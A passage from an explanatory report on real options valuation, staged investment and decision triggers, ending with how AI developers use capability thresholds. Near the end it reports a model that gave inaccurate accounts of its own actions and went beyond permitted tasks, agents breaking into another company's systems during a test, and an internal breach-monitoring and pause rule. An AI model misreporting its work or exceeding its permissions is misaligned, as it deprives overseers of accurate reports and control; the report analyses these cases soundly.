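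Many firms instead raise the discount rate for a risky project. In a staged plan this can count the same risk twice, since the analysts have already included the stalled scenario and its loss. A high rate also makes later costs look small. An outlay of 100 in a year has a present value of about 96 at 4% but 87 at 15%. The oil field Smith analyzed was worth $404 million when analysts discounted everything at 10%, and $392 million when he adjusted the oil price for risk and discounted at 5%. The second value was lower mainly because future operating costs counted for more. Brandão and colleagues agree that analysts should use risk-neutral valuation where suitable market information exists.

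The risk-free rate suits an organisation whose owners can spread their risks widely. A small organisation that could fail if it lost 70 needs to allow for that separately. Smith and McCardle do so in their first step with a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that the decision-maker would accept in place of the gamble. For a gamble X it is

−R × ln(E[exp(−X/R)]),

where R is the decision-maker's risk tolerance. Someone with an R of 200 would be roughly indifferent to an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100. Applied to the present values in the example, this formula gives about 5 for committing now and 25 for the staged plan. The pilot's advantage doubles, from 10 to about 20, because the pilot removes the outcome that a cautious organisation fears most.

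### Five valuations of one gas field

Borison shows how much these choices matter. A company can buy and develop a natural gas field for $175 million, pay $20 million for the right to do so at the same price in two years, or walk away. Borison valued the first two options with five methods from the real options literature. The amounts are in millions of dollars, net of the cost of the field or the option.

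| Method | Basis of the valuation | Develop now | Buy the option | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Share price of a similar gas company | −18 | −1 | Do neither |
| Subjective | Analysts' estimates, entered in the Black–Scholes formula for share options | 50 | 51 | Buy the option |
| Marketed asset disclaimer | The field's estimated NPV, treated as a market price | 147 | 93 | Develop now |
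| Revised classic | Decision tree, because geology is the main risk | 299 | 280 | Develop now |
| Integrated | Market data for gas prices, geologists' probabilities for the amount of gas | 50 | 105 | Buy the option |

Borison prefers Smith and Nau's integrated method. He accepts the revised classic method when time is short and rejects the other three. He objects to the marketed asset disclaimer because it ignores prices anyone can look up. Under that approach, if a company were drilling for buried IBM share certificates, its analysts would build a model of IBM's business instead of checking the share price.

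The table exaggerates the disagreement between methods because the inputs also differ. The first two rows start from 100 billion cubic feet of proved reserves, and the last three from the geologists' average estimate of 145 billion. In the third and fourth rows, the analysts value immediate development with the same reserves and price forecast, but discount at 13% in the third and 3% in the fourth. Recalculating from Borison's inputs shows that this change alone raises the field's value from about $322 million to $474 million before the purchase cost. Smith and Nau argue that option pricing and decision analysis must give consistent results if analysts apply both correctly. Borison's figures are compatible with that argument, and show that careful analysts can reach very different values when the literature leaves the choice of inputs to them.

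*Real Options: Meeting the Georgetown Challenge* (Copeland and Antikarov, 2005) appeared in the same journal issue as Borison's final version and made a rival proposal. It offered a four-step procedure as the single accepted method that practitioners had asked for. The procedure starts from the project's NPV without flexibility, as the marketed asset disclaimer does. In their earlier book, Copeland and Antikarov had argued that this required no stronger assumptions than ordinary NPV analysis, in which analysts also estimate what an untraded project would be worth in a market. That is a fair defence for a project with no market risks, but it doesn't answer Borison's objection where the company can observe some of the relevant prices.

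### Simulation and longer chains of options

Three scenarios may be too few when sales, costs and prices can all take many values. In 2000, Vinay Datar of Seattle University and Scott Mathews of Boeing devised a way to value an option from the simulations that firms already run for an NPV. Let S be the project's operating profits, valued at the launch date T years from now, and X the cost of launching it. The option is worth

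E[max(S/(1 + R)^T − X/(1 + r)^T, 0)].

The analyst draws values of the profits S and the cost X at random, discounts the profits at a rate R that reflects their risk and the cost at a lower rate r, and subtracts the discounted cost from the discounted profits. If the result is negative, the analyst replaces it with zero, because the firm wouldn't launch the project. The option's value is the average result over many draws. Unlike the Black–Scholes formula, the Datar–Mathews formula doesn't require a separate estimate of volatility.

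With both rates at about 11%, the formula gives 40.5 for the AI deployment, or 30.5 after the pilot's cost, as before. With R at 15% and r at 4%, the result after the pilot's cost is about 23.3. The steady scenario then contributes nothing, because 110 discounted at 15% is slightly less than 100 discounted at 4%. In that scenario the organisation would still gain 10 by committing when the time came. The two rates adjust for risk and don't predict what managers will do.

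Analysts can also make the hindsight error when they use the formula. S should be the value the firm expects at the launch date, given what it knows by then. If the analyst simulates the project's eventual profits instead, the formula cancels launches that went wrong for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Suppose the value in the steady scenario turns out to be 180 or 40 after deployment. A simulation that used those values for S would record a gain of 80 in half the draws and zero in the rest, giving a staged value of 38.6, when the correct figure is still 30.5.

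To value a longer chain of options, the analyst repeats the backward step. Suppose a regulator requires the organisation to pass a security review before it deploys the system at all, even in a pilot. The review costs 4 and takes six months, and the organisation has a 70% chance of passing. If it passes, it can commit for 20.5, run the pilot for 30.5, or stop for nothing, so it runs the pilot. With a discount factor of 0.95 for six months, the whole plan is worth

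0.95 × 0.70 × 30.5 − 4 = 16.3.

The 30.5 already includes the full deployment, and the 16.3 includes the pilot. Adding the values of the review, the pilot and the deployment would therefore count the deployment three times.

A tree that covers many periods can become very large. Smith notes that ten periods with two outcomes each produce a tree with 2,047 points. If an up move followed by a down move leads to the same state as the reverse, the paths merge and only 66 points remain. An analyst can't merge the paths if later choices depend on how the project reached its present state.

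### Probabilities for AI milestones

Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model*, apply staged valuation to firms that build or adopt AI. They list a firm's milestones and value its AI projects as

Σ pₛVₛ/(1 + rₛ)^Tₛ − I₀,

where pₛ is the probability of reaching milestone s, Vₛ its value if the firm gets there, rₛ a discount rate, Tₛ the time it takes, and I₀ the initial investment.

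The analysts obtain each probability in two steps. First, several experts compare the firm's options in pairs on five criteria: technical feasibility, regulatory compliance, organisational readiness, likely effect on the market, and access to data. The analysts combine these judgements into a readiness score, giving more weight to experts with more relevant knowledge. They can give less weight to experts with a financial interest. Second, they convert the score into a probability using success rates from comparable technology projects, company acquisitions or venture capital investments.

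The second step largely determines the result, and it has the weakest support. Kurz and colleagues acknowledge that the score is not a calibrated probability and that their success rates are "illustrative priors", because nobody has yet recorded enough AI milestones to measure the actual rates. The method checks for contradictory comparisons, but experts can be consistent and still be wrong. It does let critics see and challenge each probability, which is difficult when an analyst hides the same beliefs in a single growth rate.

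Their one case is a Swiss start-up that makes software for energy trading.

| Milestone | Time in years | Probability | Contribution to value (CHF millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stable system, two pilots being set up | 0.25 | 0.82 | 11.0 |
| 2. Two paying pilot customers | 0.5 | 0.67 | 21.4 |
| 3. First recurring revenue | 1 | 0.52 | 33.0 |
| 4. Ten or more customers, own model in use | 2 | 0.38 | 44.6 |

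The contributions add up to CHF 110 million. Subtracting 15 million of investment and adding 5 million for the existing business gives exactly CHF 100 million, the valuation the firm was seeking from investors. Kurz and colleagues treat the match as evidence of internal consistency. Because they took their inputs from the firm's own plan for investors, which already included the CHF 100 million valuation, the match is only weak evidence that the firm is worth that much.

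The formula also ignores the investors' right to withhold money. They will release CHF 13.5 million of the 15 million only if the firm reaches the second milestone, and with a probability of 0.33 they will keep that money. This right is worth over CHF 4 million, but the calculation subtracts the full 15 million regardless. The formula may also double count, because the value at each milestone includes the value of later opportunities, and the formula then adds the later milestones separately.

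Kurz and colleagues conclude that the risk is concentrated in the fourth milestone. Lowering its probability by 0.10 removes CHF 11.7 million, more than the same change at any other milestone. (They put its share of the total range at more than 60%, but their own figures give about 52%.) Their test changes one probability and holds the others fixed, even though failure at any milestone ends the project. If the second probability falls from 0.67 to 0.57 and the firm's chances at each later step stay the same, the third and fourth probabilities must fall in proportion. The loss is then about CHF 14.8 million instead of the 3.2 million they report. By this calculation, the fourth milestone matters least of the four, and investors have more reason to question whether the pilot customers will pay.

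## Valuing a plan from a few scenarios without stated probabilities

Planners often have a few scenarios but no probabilities they are willing to defend. Collan, Fullér and Mezei (2009), in *A Fuzzy Pay-Off Method for Real Option Valuation*, proposed valuing an option from the scenarios alone. Analysts estimate a project's NPV in the worst, base and best cases and put the three numbers into a formula. But the formula gives each case a fixed weight, so analysts who use it adopt a set of probabilities they didn't choose.

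### The triangle of possibility

The method uses fuzzy sets, which allow partial membership. In an example from *COG-FPOM* (Borges, Dória Neto and colleagues, 2017), a 28-year-old might belong to the set of young people to degree 0.7. If we know only that a person is young, we can also read 0.7 as the degree of possibility that the person is 28. Unlike probabilities, degrees of possibility needn't add up to 1. Several ages can be fully possible at once, and a fully possible outcome may still be improbable.

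In the pay-off method, the base case has possibility 1. Possibility falls in a straight line to 0 at the worst case on one side and the best case on the other, forming a triangle. The AI deployment has net values of −70 in the worst case, 10 in the base case and 120 in the best case, so a value of 65, halfway between base and best, has possibility 0.5, which doesn't mean a 50% chance.

Let a be the base value, α the distance from worst to base, and β the distance from base to best. For each level γ between 0 and 1, the analyst takes the interval of values whose possibility is at least γ and finds its midpoint. The possibilistic mean is the average of these midpoints, each weighted by 2γ so that intervals close to the base count for more. For a triangle A it is

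E(A) = a + (β − α)/6.

Collan and colleagues value a project that managers can abandon by multiplying E(A+), the mean of the part of the triangle above zero, by that part's share of the total area.

| Position of zero | E(A+) | Positive share of the area |
|---|---|---|
| At or below the worst case | a + (β − α)/6 | 1 |
| Between worst and base | a + (β − α)/6 + (α − a)³/(6α²) | 1 − (α − a)²/(α(α + β)) |
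| Between base and best | (a + β)³/(6β²) | (a + β)²/(β(α + β)) |
| At or above the best case | 0 | 0 |

### A decision about a cancer drug

Favato and Vecchiato combined this method with the 2 × 2 scenario matrix to help a biotechnology company whose only asset was an experimental drug for follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing cancer. One of them advised the company's board. The company had finished Phase I, which tests doses and side effects, and had to decide whether to spend $10.2 million on Phase II, a small trial in patients. It would use the results to decide whether to spend another $44 million on Phase III, a large comparison with the existing treatment.

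The matrix compares the drug's efficacy and safety with those of the standard treatment. To beat the standard treatment on both, the drug had to put more than 40% of patients into complete remission and cause severe side effects in fewer than 40%.

| Efficacy | Safety | Likely use | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Second treatment, when the first stops working | 78.9 |
| Better | Worse | Third treatment, for patients strong enough to tolerate it | 10.9 |
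| Worse | Better | Third treatment, for frail patients | 13.2 |
| Worse | Worse | None, so the company stops | 0 |

The triangle allows only one base case, so Favato and Vecchiato merged the two middle outcomes. Their text describes an equal average, which would be 12.05, but their table uses weights of 60% and 40%, which give 11.8. The difference changes the final result by less than 0.2. More importantly, the valuation does depend on probabilities, because the 60% and 40% are probabilities estimated from Phase I data and the cash flows already include a 50% chance of regulatory approval.

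None of the values is negative, so the first row of the formula table applies:

11.8 + (67.1 − 11.8)/6 = 21.02.

Subtracting the $10.2 million for Phase II leaves $10.82 million. The board committed the money, and the drug went into Phase II. Favato and Vecchiato report that the directors gained confidence more from seeing the possible returns as a simple triangle, which they could connect to efficacy and safety, than from the positive figure.

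### The hidden weights

Writing α and β in terms of the three cases turns the possibilistic mean into

E(A) = (worst + 4 × base + best)/6.

An analyst who assigned probabilities of 1/6 to the worst case, 4/6 to the base case and 1/6 to the best case would also get 21.02. When all the values are positive, the method is therefore an ordinary weighted average whose weights are hidden from the analyst.

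Collan and colleagues take the weights from an existing definition of the possibilistic mean and offer no evidence that these weights suit investment projects. *A Possibilistic and Probabilistic Approach to Precautionary Saving* (2017) treats that definition as one case of a general formula, in which the analyst chooses how much each level of possibility counts. Counting all levels equally would give weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and a value of 25.6 for the drug. Replacing 2γ with 3γ² would give weights of 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8, and a value of 18.7. The two extremes receive equal weights under every choice, although there is no reason to expect complete success and complete failure to be equally likely in a drug trial.

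Favato and Vecchiato describe the best and worst cases as "virtually impossible". That description fits the outer limits of a range better than the corners of a scenario matrix, which are futures that planners take seriously. New drugs often turn out to be no better than old ones. Favato and Vecchiato put the chance of approval at 36% for a cancer drug in early development and about 50% for one that reaches the end of Phase II. These figures imply that about 72% of drugs get through Phase II, so the worst case should have a weight of about 28% instead of 17%.

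The board's decision still holds after this correction. To recover the plan's $10.2 million, the best case needs a probability of only about 2.5% if the chance of failure is 28%, and about 10% if it is 70%. The directors could have discussed those thresholds with their clinical staff without using fuzzy sets, though the answer would still have depended on the cash-flow estimates.

### The comparison with Black–Scholes

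Favato and Vecchiato checked their result of $10.82 million against the Black–Scholes formula, which gave $10.97 million, within 1.3% of theirs. They concluded that the pay-off method was at least as reliable as Black–Scholes.

The agreement depends on using different weights for the two methods. Favato and Vecchiato calculated Black–Scholes values of 30.41, 2.82 and 0 for the best, base and worst cases, and gave each a weight of 33%. With the pay-off method's weights, the Black–Scholes average falls to 6.95, 36% below 10.82. With exact thirds in both methods, the pay-off result rises to 20.0, while the Black–Scholes result is 11.08.

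The formula also valued a different option from the one the company held. Assuming that the company could choose to pay $10.2 million for the drug project in 16 years, when the patent expires, reproduces the published figures. But the company had to pay that sum immediately, in return for the right to spend $44 million on Phase III after seeing the results. It expected to be selling the drug in year 3, so it would have to decide on Phase III before then. The calculation deducts 5% a year for delay, which removes more than half of the project's value over 16 years. Shortening the option's life to two years and changing nothing else nearly doubles the equally weighted result, from 11.1 to 21.5.

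The 40% volatility came from three months of the company's share price, a short record for a 16-year option. Volatility affects the result less than the option's life does, since doubling the volatility raises the result only to 12.9. But according to the article, the company listed on the stock exchange after the move to Phase II, so the board may have had no share price to use when it decided.

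Favato, Cottingham and Isachenkova (2015) made a broader comparison, between the pay-off value and the average price from thirteen option pricing models, and regarded the pay-off method as a successful replacement for them. Kozlova, Collan and Luukka (2016), in *Comparison of the Datar-Mathews Method and the Fuzzy Pay-Off Method*, found that the two methods' results seemed consistent. However, an average over thirteen models can hide large differences among them, and agreement on some projects doesn't show that the fixed weights suit another project.

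### When some outcomes are losses

The drug case did not test how the formula values the right to stop, because the company had already replaced the worst outcome with zero before drawing the triangle. If the company had been obliged to run Phase III whatever Phase II showed, it would have lost about 44 in the worst case, ignoring discounting and tax, and the possibilistic mean would be 13.7. Allowing it to stop should raise the value, but the formula's second row gives 13.1.

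The right to stop therefore seems to have a negative value, which is impossible because the holder can ignore it. The result also depends too much on how the analyst enters the right. Replacing the loss with zero by hand gives 21.0, while leaving the formula to do it gives 13.1. After the cost of Phase II, the company would expect to gain 10.8 from the plan by the first method and 2.9 by the second.

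Borges and colleagues found that the method could produce negative option values and attributed this to the possibilistic mean. The more specific cause is the multiplication by the positive share of the area. When an interval extends below zero, the formula for E(A+) replaces its lower end with zero, so E(A+) already allows for the right to stop, and the multiplication reduces the value a second time. The general formula for possibilistic expected utility in *The effect of prudence on the optimal allocation* (2018) confirms this. Applied to max(x, 0), the payoff of a project that can be abandoned, it gives E(A+) without the positive-share factor. Leaving that factor out would raise the value with the right to stop to 18.2, and the right itself would be worth about 4.6.

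Borges and colleagues replace the possibilistic mean with the triangle's centre of gravity. When all the values are positive, this gives each case a weight of one third, and the drug's value rises from 21.0 to 30.2. Their version never produces a negative option value. It is mathematically identical to treating the triangle as an ordinary probability distribution and averaging max(x, 0) over it, so the distinction between possibility and probability no longer affects the answer.

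In their first test, Collan and colleagues took a project with values of about −243, −68 and 222 from an article by Datar and Mathews, and obtained 13.56 where the earlier article had 8. They attributed the gap to differences in the distributions. But the third row of the formula table, which follows from their general equations, gives 8.0 for these values. One obtains 13.56 by using a sixth of the best value as E(A+), without accounting for possibility having already fallen to 0.77 at zero. The match with Datar and Mathews's result is probably a coincidence, because the centre-of-gravity version gives 27.1 for the same triangle.

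For the AI deployment, this method favours committing at once, whereas the planners' own weights had put the staged plan ahead by 10. Collan and colleagues suggest using the possibilistic mean as the ordinary NPV, which makes committing now worth (−70 + 40 + 120)/6 = 15. With the right to stop, the formula gives 16.2. The year's delay and the cost of the pilot reduce the staged plan's value to 0.9 × 16.2 − 10 = 4.6.

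Correcting the double reduction raises the staged value only to 11.5, so the weights cause most of the reversal. If the fast and stalled scenarios are equally likely, a perfect pilot is worthwhile when each has a probability above about 18%, but the method fixes each weight at just under 17%. Planners who used the method to avoid a dispute about probabilities would unknowingly accept weights that favour skipping the pilot.

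### Ease of use and later refinements

The pay-off method's simplicity is a good argument for it, although a weighted average of three scenarios is just as easy to calculate, and everyone can see and dispute its weights. Collan (2011) repeats a common criticism that option models from the 1970s are hard for practitioners to use. The pay-off method needs no volatility estimate or simulation, and an analyst can set it up in an ordinary spreadsheet. Managers can redraw the triangle as news arrives, narrowing it when they become less uncertain. *Granular fuzzy pay-off method for real option valuation* attributes the method's wide use to this simplicity.

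Collan and colleagues also offered a variant in which the managers' own probabilities set the height of the shape at each of the three cases. This uses the managers' beliefs but loses the advantage of not having to ask for probabilities. Another variant replaces the triangle with a trapezoid, whose flat top accommodates two base cases. Favato and Vecchiato recommend the trapezoid for future work because it avoids merging the middle cells of the matrix. For the drug, it would give 21.2, with weights of 1/6 for each extreme and 1/3 for each middle outcome.

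Borges and colleagues adapted the method to the closure of old oil fields, where stopping has a cost or a resale value instead of a payoff of zero. They subtract the expected payoff from closure before drawing the triangle and add it back after the calculation. In a trial with invented forecasts, the right to close a field early was worth $4.16 million. Stoklasa, Luukka and Collan rebuilt the method in what they call its first fully possibilistic form (*Possibilistic fuzzy pay–off method for real option valuation*, 2020).

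Favato and Vecchiato kept the cash-flow model in their version simple so that the directors could follow it, and concede that simulation would have made the estimates more reliable. Managers who had not helped to build the scenarios found it harder to understand where the numbers came from. Favato and Vecchiato also expect the method to work less well in fast-moving industries such as mobile communications, where new technologies and customer needs appear faster than planners can write scenarios about them.

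## Deciding when to commit

In the AI example, the organisation decides at the end of the one-year pilot. Many options have no set decision date. A landowner can build this year, next year or in ten years, while the value of the finished building rises and falls. The holder of such an option needs a trigger for committing.

### The trigger for a value that moves at random

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) derives the investment trigger for a firm that can pay an irreversible cost for a project at any time. In the model, the project's value and cost both move randomly, and the firm watches the ratio between them. The argument is easier to follow if the cost is fixed at I and only the value, V, moves.

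The rule for when to invest is based on the assumption that the project's value, V, follows geometric Brownian motion, so its percentage changes are random and independent of earlier ones. The rule uses the volatility σ of V, the interest rate r and the payout rate δ, which is the finished project's annual income as a share of its value. A firm that waits goes without this income.

Suppose the firm picks a trigger V* above today's value and invests when V first reaches it. It will then gain V* − I. But it may wait a long time, and V may never get there, so the gain is worth less today. For geometric Brownian motion, the analyst multiplies it by (V/V*)^b, which makes the plan worth

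(V* − I) × (V/V*)^b,

where

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

This formula for b follows from the requirement that an option the firm keeps must earn the interest rate on average, after an adjustment for risk. A higher trigger brings a larger gain, but a later and less certain one. Setting the derivative with respect to V* to zero gives the best compromise:

V* = b/(b − 1) × I.

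Economists usually derive the same rule from two conditions that hold at the trigger. The first, value matching, is that the option is worth exactly V* − I, the firm's payoff from exercising it. If the option were worth more, the firm should keep waiting. The second, smooth pasting, is that a small rise in the project's value, V, raises the option's value by the same amount. If the two amounts differed, the firm could do better by moving the trigger slightly.

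When the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4% and volatility is 20%, b is ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2, and the trigger is twice the cost. If a project costs 100 and its value is 150, the firm would gain 50 by investing at once, but the option is worth (200 − 100) × (150/200)² = 56.25, so the firm should wait. At a volatility of 40%, b falls to about 1.37 and the trigger rises to about 3.7 times the cost. The next table gives the trigger as a multiple of cost for other values, with the interest rate still at 4%.

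| Volatility | Payout rate 2% | Payout rate 4% | Payout rate 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 6.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

McDonald and Siegel's simulations also put the trigger at about twice the investment cost for inputs they considered reasonable. The table shows how much the trigger depends on those inputs. A firm that gives up more income by waiting should wait less, and one that gives up nothing should never invest, because it can hold the option forever at no cost.

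A firm can wait decades for the trigger. Suppose V starts at 100, equal to the cost, and grows by 4% a year on average. At a volatility of 20%, the firm has about an even chance of still waiting after 15 years. At a volatility of 40%, it has a 48% chance of never investing.

McDonald and Siegel applied the same analysis to scrapping a project. With both rates at 4% and a volatility of 20%, an owner who could permanently scrap a project and receive 100 should keep it until its value falls to 50. Waiting that long makes sense only because scrapping is permanent. A developer that can pause a hosted AI service and reopen it next week has little reason to keep it running when serious doubts arise.

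### When the rule fails

Some of the assumptions are easy to relax. If the right to invest expires, the trigger falls as the expiry date approaches, and with both rates at 4% it equals the investment cost at expiry. The trigger is also lower if the firm can recover part of its outlay later.

Other changes affect whether a fixed trigger is the right kind of rule. *Variational View to Optimal Stopping Problems for Diffusion Processes and Threshold Strategies* (2015) examines in general which random processes make it best to invest at a fixed level of value. *Real Options and Threshold Strategies* (2015) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a trigger to be optimal and proves that an optimal trigger must exceed the cost. Its conditions yield an explicit formula for geometric Brownian motion and for a variant in which the value changes by random amounts instead of random percentages,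 but not for a mean-reverting value, which tends to return to a normal level. Many analysts think commodity prices behave this way. A firm that applied McDonald and Siegel's formula to such a price would treat a temporary peak as likely to last.

A new law, a serious accident or a better version can also change the value of an AI deployment overnight, and a formula based on small, continuous changes understates this risk. The rule also leaves out the effect of rivals.

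The largest difference is in how the organisation learns. In McDonald and Siegel's model, the firm learns by watching V, which costs nothing. In the AI example, full deployment is worth 120.5 on average and costs 100. If that value varied randomly over time with a volatility of 20%, the organisation would follow the rule by waiting until it reached 200. But the organisation finds out which scenario it is in by running the pilot, and it could learn less from years of watching than from one year of the pilot. The rule suits decisions where new information comes from outside, such as whether to open a mine when the price of copper is moving. The staged calculation is the better guide for a project that the organisation has to try in order to understand.

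### From a value to something people can measure

The value V cannot be observed directly, so to use a trigger, the organisation has to replace V with something its staff can measure and decide in advance who will act on the measurement.

Suppose the organisation decides to wait until full deployment is worth 200 million. Its analysts estimate that each percentage point of staff tasks the system completes without correction adds 4 million to the value, so the organisation would commit when the system reaches 50%. If the staff test 100 tasks a month, chance can easily move the result by 10 points either way, so a result of 50% is compatible with a value anywhere from 160 million to 240 million. Testing 400 tasks a month would halve that margin to 5 points.

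When the true figure is slightly below the 50% threshold, frequent testing will eventually produce a reading above it by chance. The organisation can guard against this by requiring two successive readings above the threshold before it spends 100 million. But it should suspend access for suspected misuse after a single reading, because a false alarm interrupts service for a few days, while missed misuse may do far more harm.

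The next table has three triggers for the organisation. All the details are invented.

| Measurement and level | Owner | Lead time | Prepared action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of 400 sample tasks completed without correction, two months running | Head of operations | 3 months to install equipment | Sign the supply contract already drafted |
| One credible report of serious misuse that the safeguards missed | Duty safety officer | 1 hour | Cancel access keys under the suspension clause |
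| A capability score at one-eighth of the dangerous level | Head of security | 12 months to build safeguards | Release reserved money and reassign named staff |

The owner should be one person with the authority to act without calling a meeting. The action should be prepared in advance, because any work left until the trigger fires adds to the lead time, the time between the decision to act and when the action takes effect.

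Lead time explains the one-eighth in the last row. If safeguards take L months to build and the indicator doubles every D months, work has to start when the indicator stands at

critical level × 2^(−L/D).

If safeguards take 12 months to prepare and an indicator doubles every 4 months, the indicator will double three times during the work, so preparation must start when it reaches one-eighth of the critical level. If the indicator doubles every 7 months, preparation can wait until it reaches about 30% of that level. An organisation that measures every three months and needs another month to approve the money has a total lead time of up to 16 months, which lowers the two starting points to one-sixteenth and about one-fifth of the critical level.

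People in the organisation may disagree about whether the indicator doubles every 4 months or every 7. If they start work on the safeguards when the indicator is at one-eighth of its critical level and the slower rate is right, the safeguards are ready nine months early. If they wait until 30% and the faster rate is right, the indicator reaches the critical level in less than seven months and the safeguards arrive about five months late. If each month of early readiness costs 1 million and each month of lateness costs 10 million, starting at one-eighth has the lower expected cost when the probability of the faster rate is above about 15%. Colleagues who put that probability at 30% and 80% can therefore agree on when to start.

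Long lead times don't always call for an early start. Majd and Pindyck (1987), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, found that uncertainty discourages investment more when projects take time to build. Their result applies to a firm that can benefit from waiting for information before each outlay. But an organisation that needs safeguards faces a danger that arrives whether or not they are ready, so a longer construction time makes waiting more dangerous.

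### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, has used triggers with very long lead times to plan London's defences against tidal floods. It and its partners published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) presents the plan as an early example of adaptive pathways, an approach in which planners map several possible sequences of works and choose among them as conditions change.

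The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) assumes that the sea will rise 90 cm by 2100 but can be adapted to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. The planners chose ten indicators to monitor because the risk depends on the condition of the flood walls and the number of people living behind them, as well as on sea level.

The Environment Agency checks the indicators for its Thames Estuary 2100 plan every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. It has kept roughly to that schedule, with reports in 2016 and 2021 and a summary of the 15-year review added to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page in August 2026.

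The second report led to earlier deadlines. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews* lists the report's main findings, including that sea level rise in the estuary had accelerated over recent decades and that climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster. Upgrading the defences will also take significantly longer than planners had thought, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project*. The defences include the Thames Barrier, which closes against storm tides, as well as eight other major barriers and more than 330 km of walls and embankments. JBA Consulting's *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* describes a detailed study of the lead times for raising defences downstream of the Barrier.

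The Environment Agency therefore brought the deadline for adapting the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier forward by 15 years, to 2050. It also brought forward the choice of how to replace or improve the Barrier, from 2050 to 2040, while keeping every option open until then. The chosen option has to be in place by 2070. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists both changes.

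That leaves 30 years between the choice and the finished works. If, for example, the sea rises 1 cm a year during that time, the agency must choose while the water is still 30 cm below the level at which the present Barrier becomes inadequate. At 1.5 cm a year, that margin is 45 cm. If the sea rises faster or the works take longer, the agency must choose earlier and with less information. Moving the decision to 2040 gave the agency ten more years for design and construction but ten fewer years of observation before it has to choose.

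The Thames plan is good evidence that an organisation can keep measuring for well over a decade and change its planned dates when the measurements change. It is weaker evidence that the organisation will act when a trigger is reached, since nobody has yet had to commit to the most expensive works. The Thames planners also have an easier problem than AI developers, because the sea rises slowly and anyone can check a tide gauge.

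### Capability thresholds at AI companies

Several AI developers use triggers called capability thresholds. When a model reaches one, the developer is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of thresholds first published in December 2023, sets a High threshold for cybersecurity and a Critical one above it. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

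OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. This sequence for 2026 comes from the company's announcements, and the release date comes from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

| Date | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a cybersecurity test | OpenAI restricted research work that could run code, and paused some training for two weeks |
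| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical | It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI was still testing its safeguards | It kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | The new security requirements were in place | It restarted that run |
| 1 September | OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical | It judged its safeguards good enough for release |
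| 3 September | No new finding | It released Astra, with advanced cybersecurity work open at first only to a small group of testers |

The trigger on 7 August is the most useful feature of this sequence. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company acted on the grounds that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, more than three weeks before it was confident that Astra had reached it. Acting on a lower standard of proof gave OpenAI lead time, but some of the work took longer than that. On 1 September, the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

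A developer that starts work on safeguards too late can delay the release, though it loses money and customers by doing so. Delaying a release gives less protection against harm from a model used inside the company. OpenAI's staff were already using Astra by the time tests showed what it could do. The July break-in, which involved a different model, had shown that a model can do damage before any customer has access to it. To protect against such damage, OpenAI would have needed a trigger based on the next model's likely capabilities, as with the one-eighth rule.

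Measurement was also harder than on the Thames. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks that exploit known flaws. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test measures, and OpenAI worried that Astra's training data had included some of the test material. Its staff built a new test from 20 recent flaws and asked experts to assess Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. The final decision rested on judgement, because a score can't determine whether words in the threshold such as "many" and "hardened" apply.

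OpenAI could continue after reaching the threshold if it decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI both set that standard and judged whether Astra met it. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had other safeguards, including limits on who could use the strongest cyber functions. But the announcement doesn't give a minimum score that Astra had to reach, so an outsider can't tell what result would have led OpenAI not to release it.

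OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a more exact rule for stopping work inside the company. A monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule specifies a measurement, owners, a deadline and an action, and pausing is the default when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, which gives some idea of the resources required to keep such a trigger ready.

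OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, four weeks after releasing its predecessor, Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the new model was more deceptive than the earlier one in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". That bar concerned the model's conduct, and OpenAI had given no public figure for it. The company had released Astra even though it had crossed the Critical threshold, the highest one OpenAI had published for cyber abilities.

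OpenAI released later models in the GPT-6.1 series. Its *Safety* page lists a safety addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, dated 26 October, and links to GPT-6.1 Sol. The company had promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework, but the safety announcements it listed between 7 October and 9 November include no new version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safety reviews at successive stages from research through internal use to public release.

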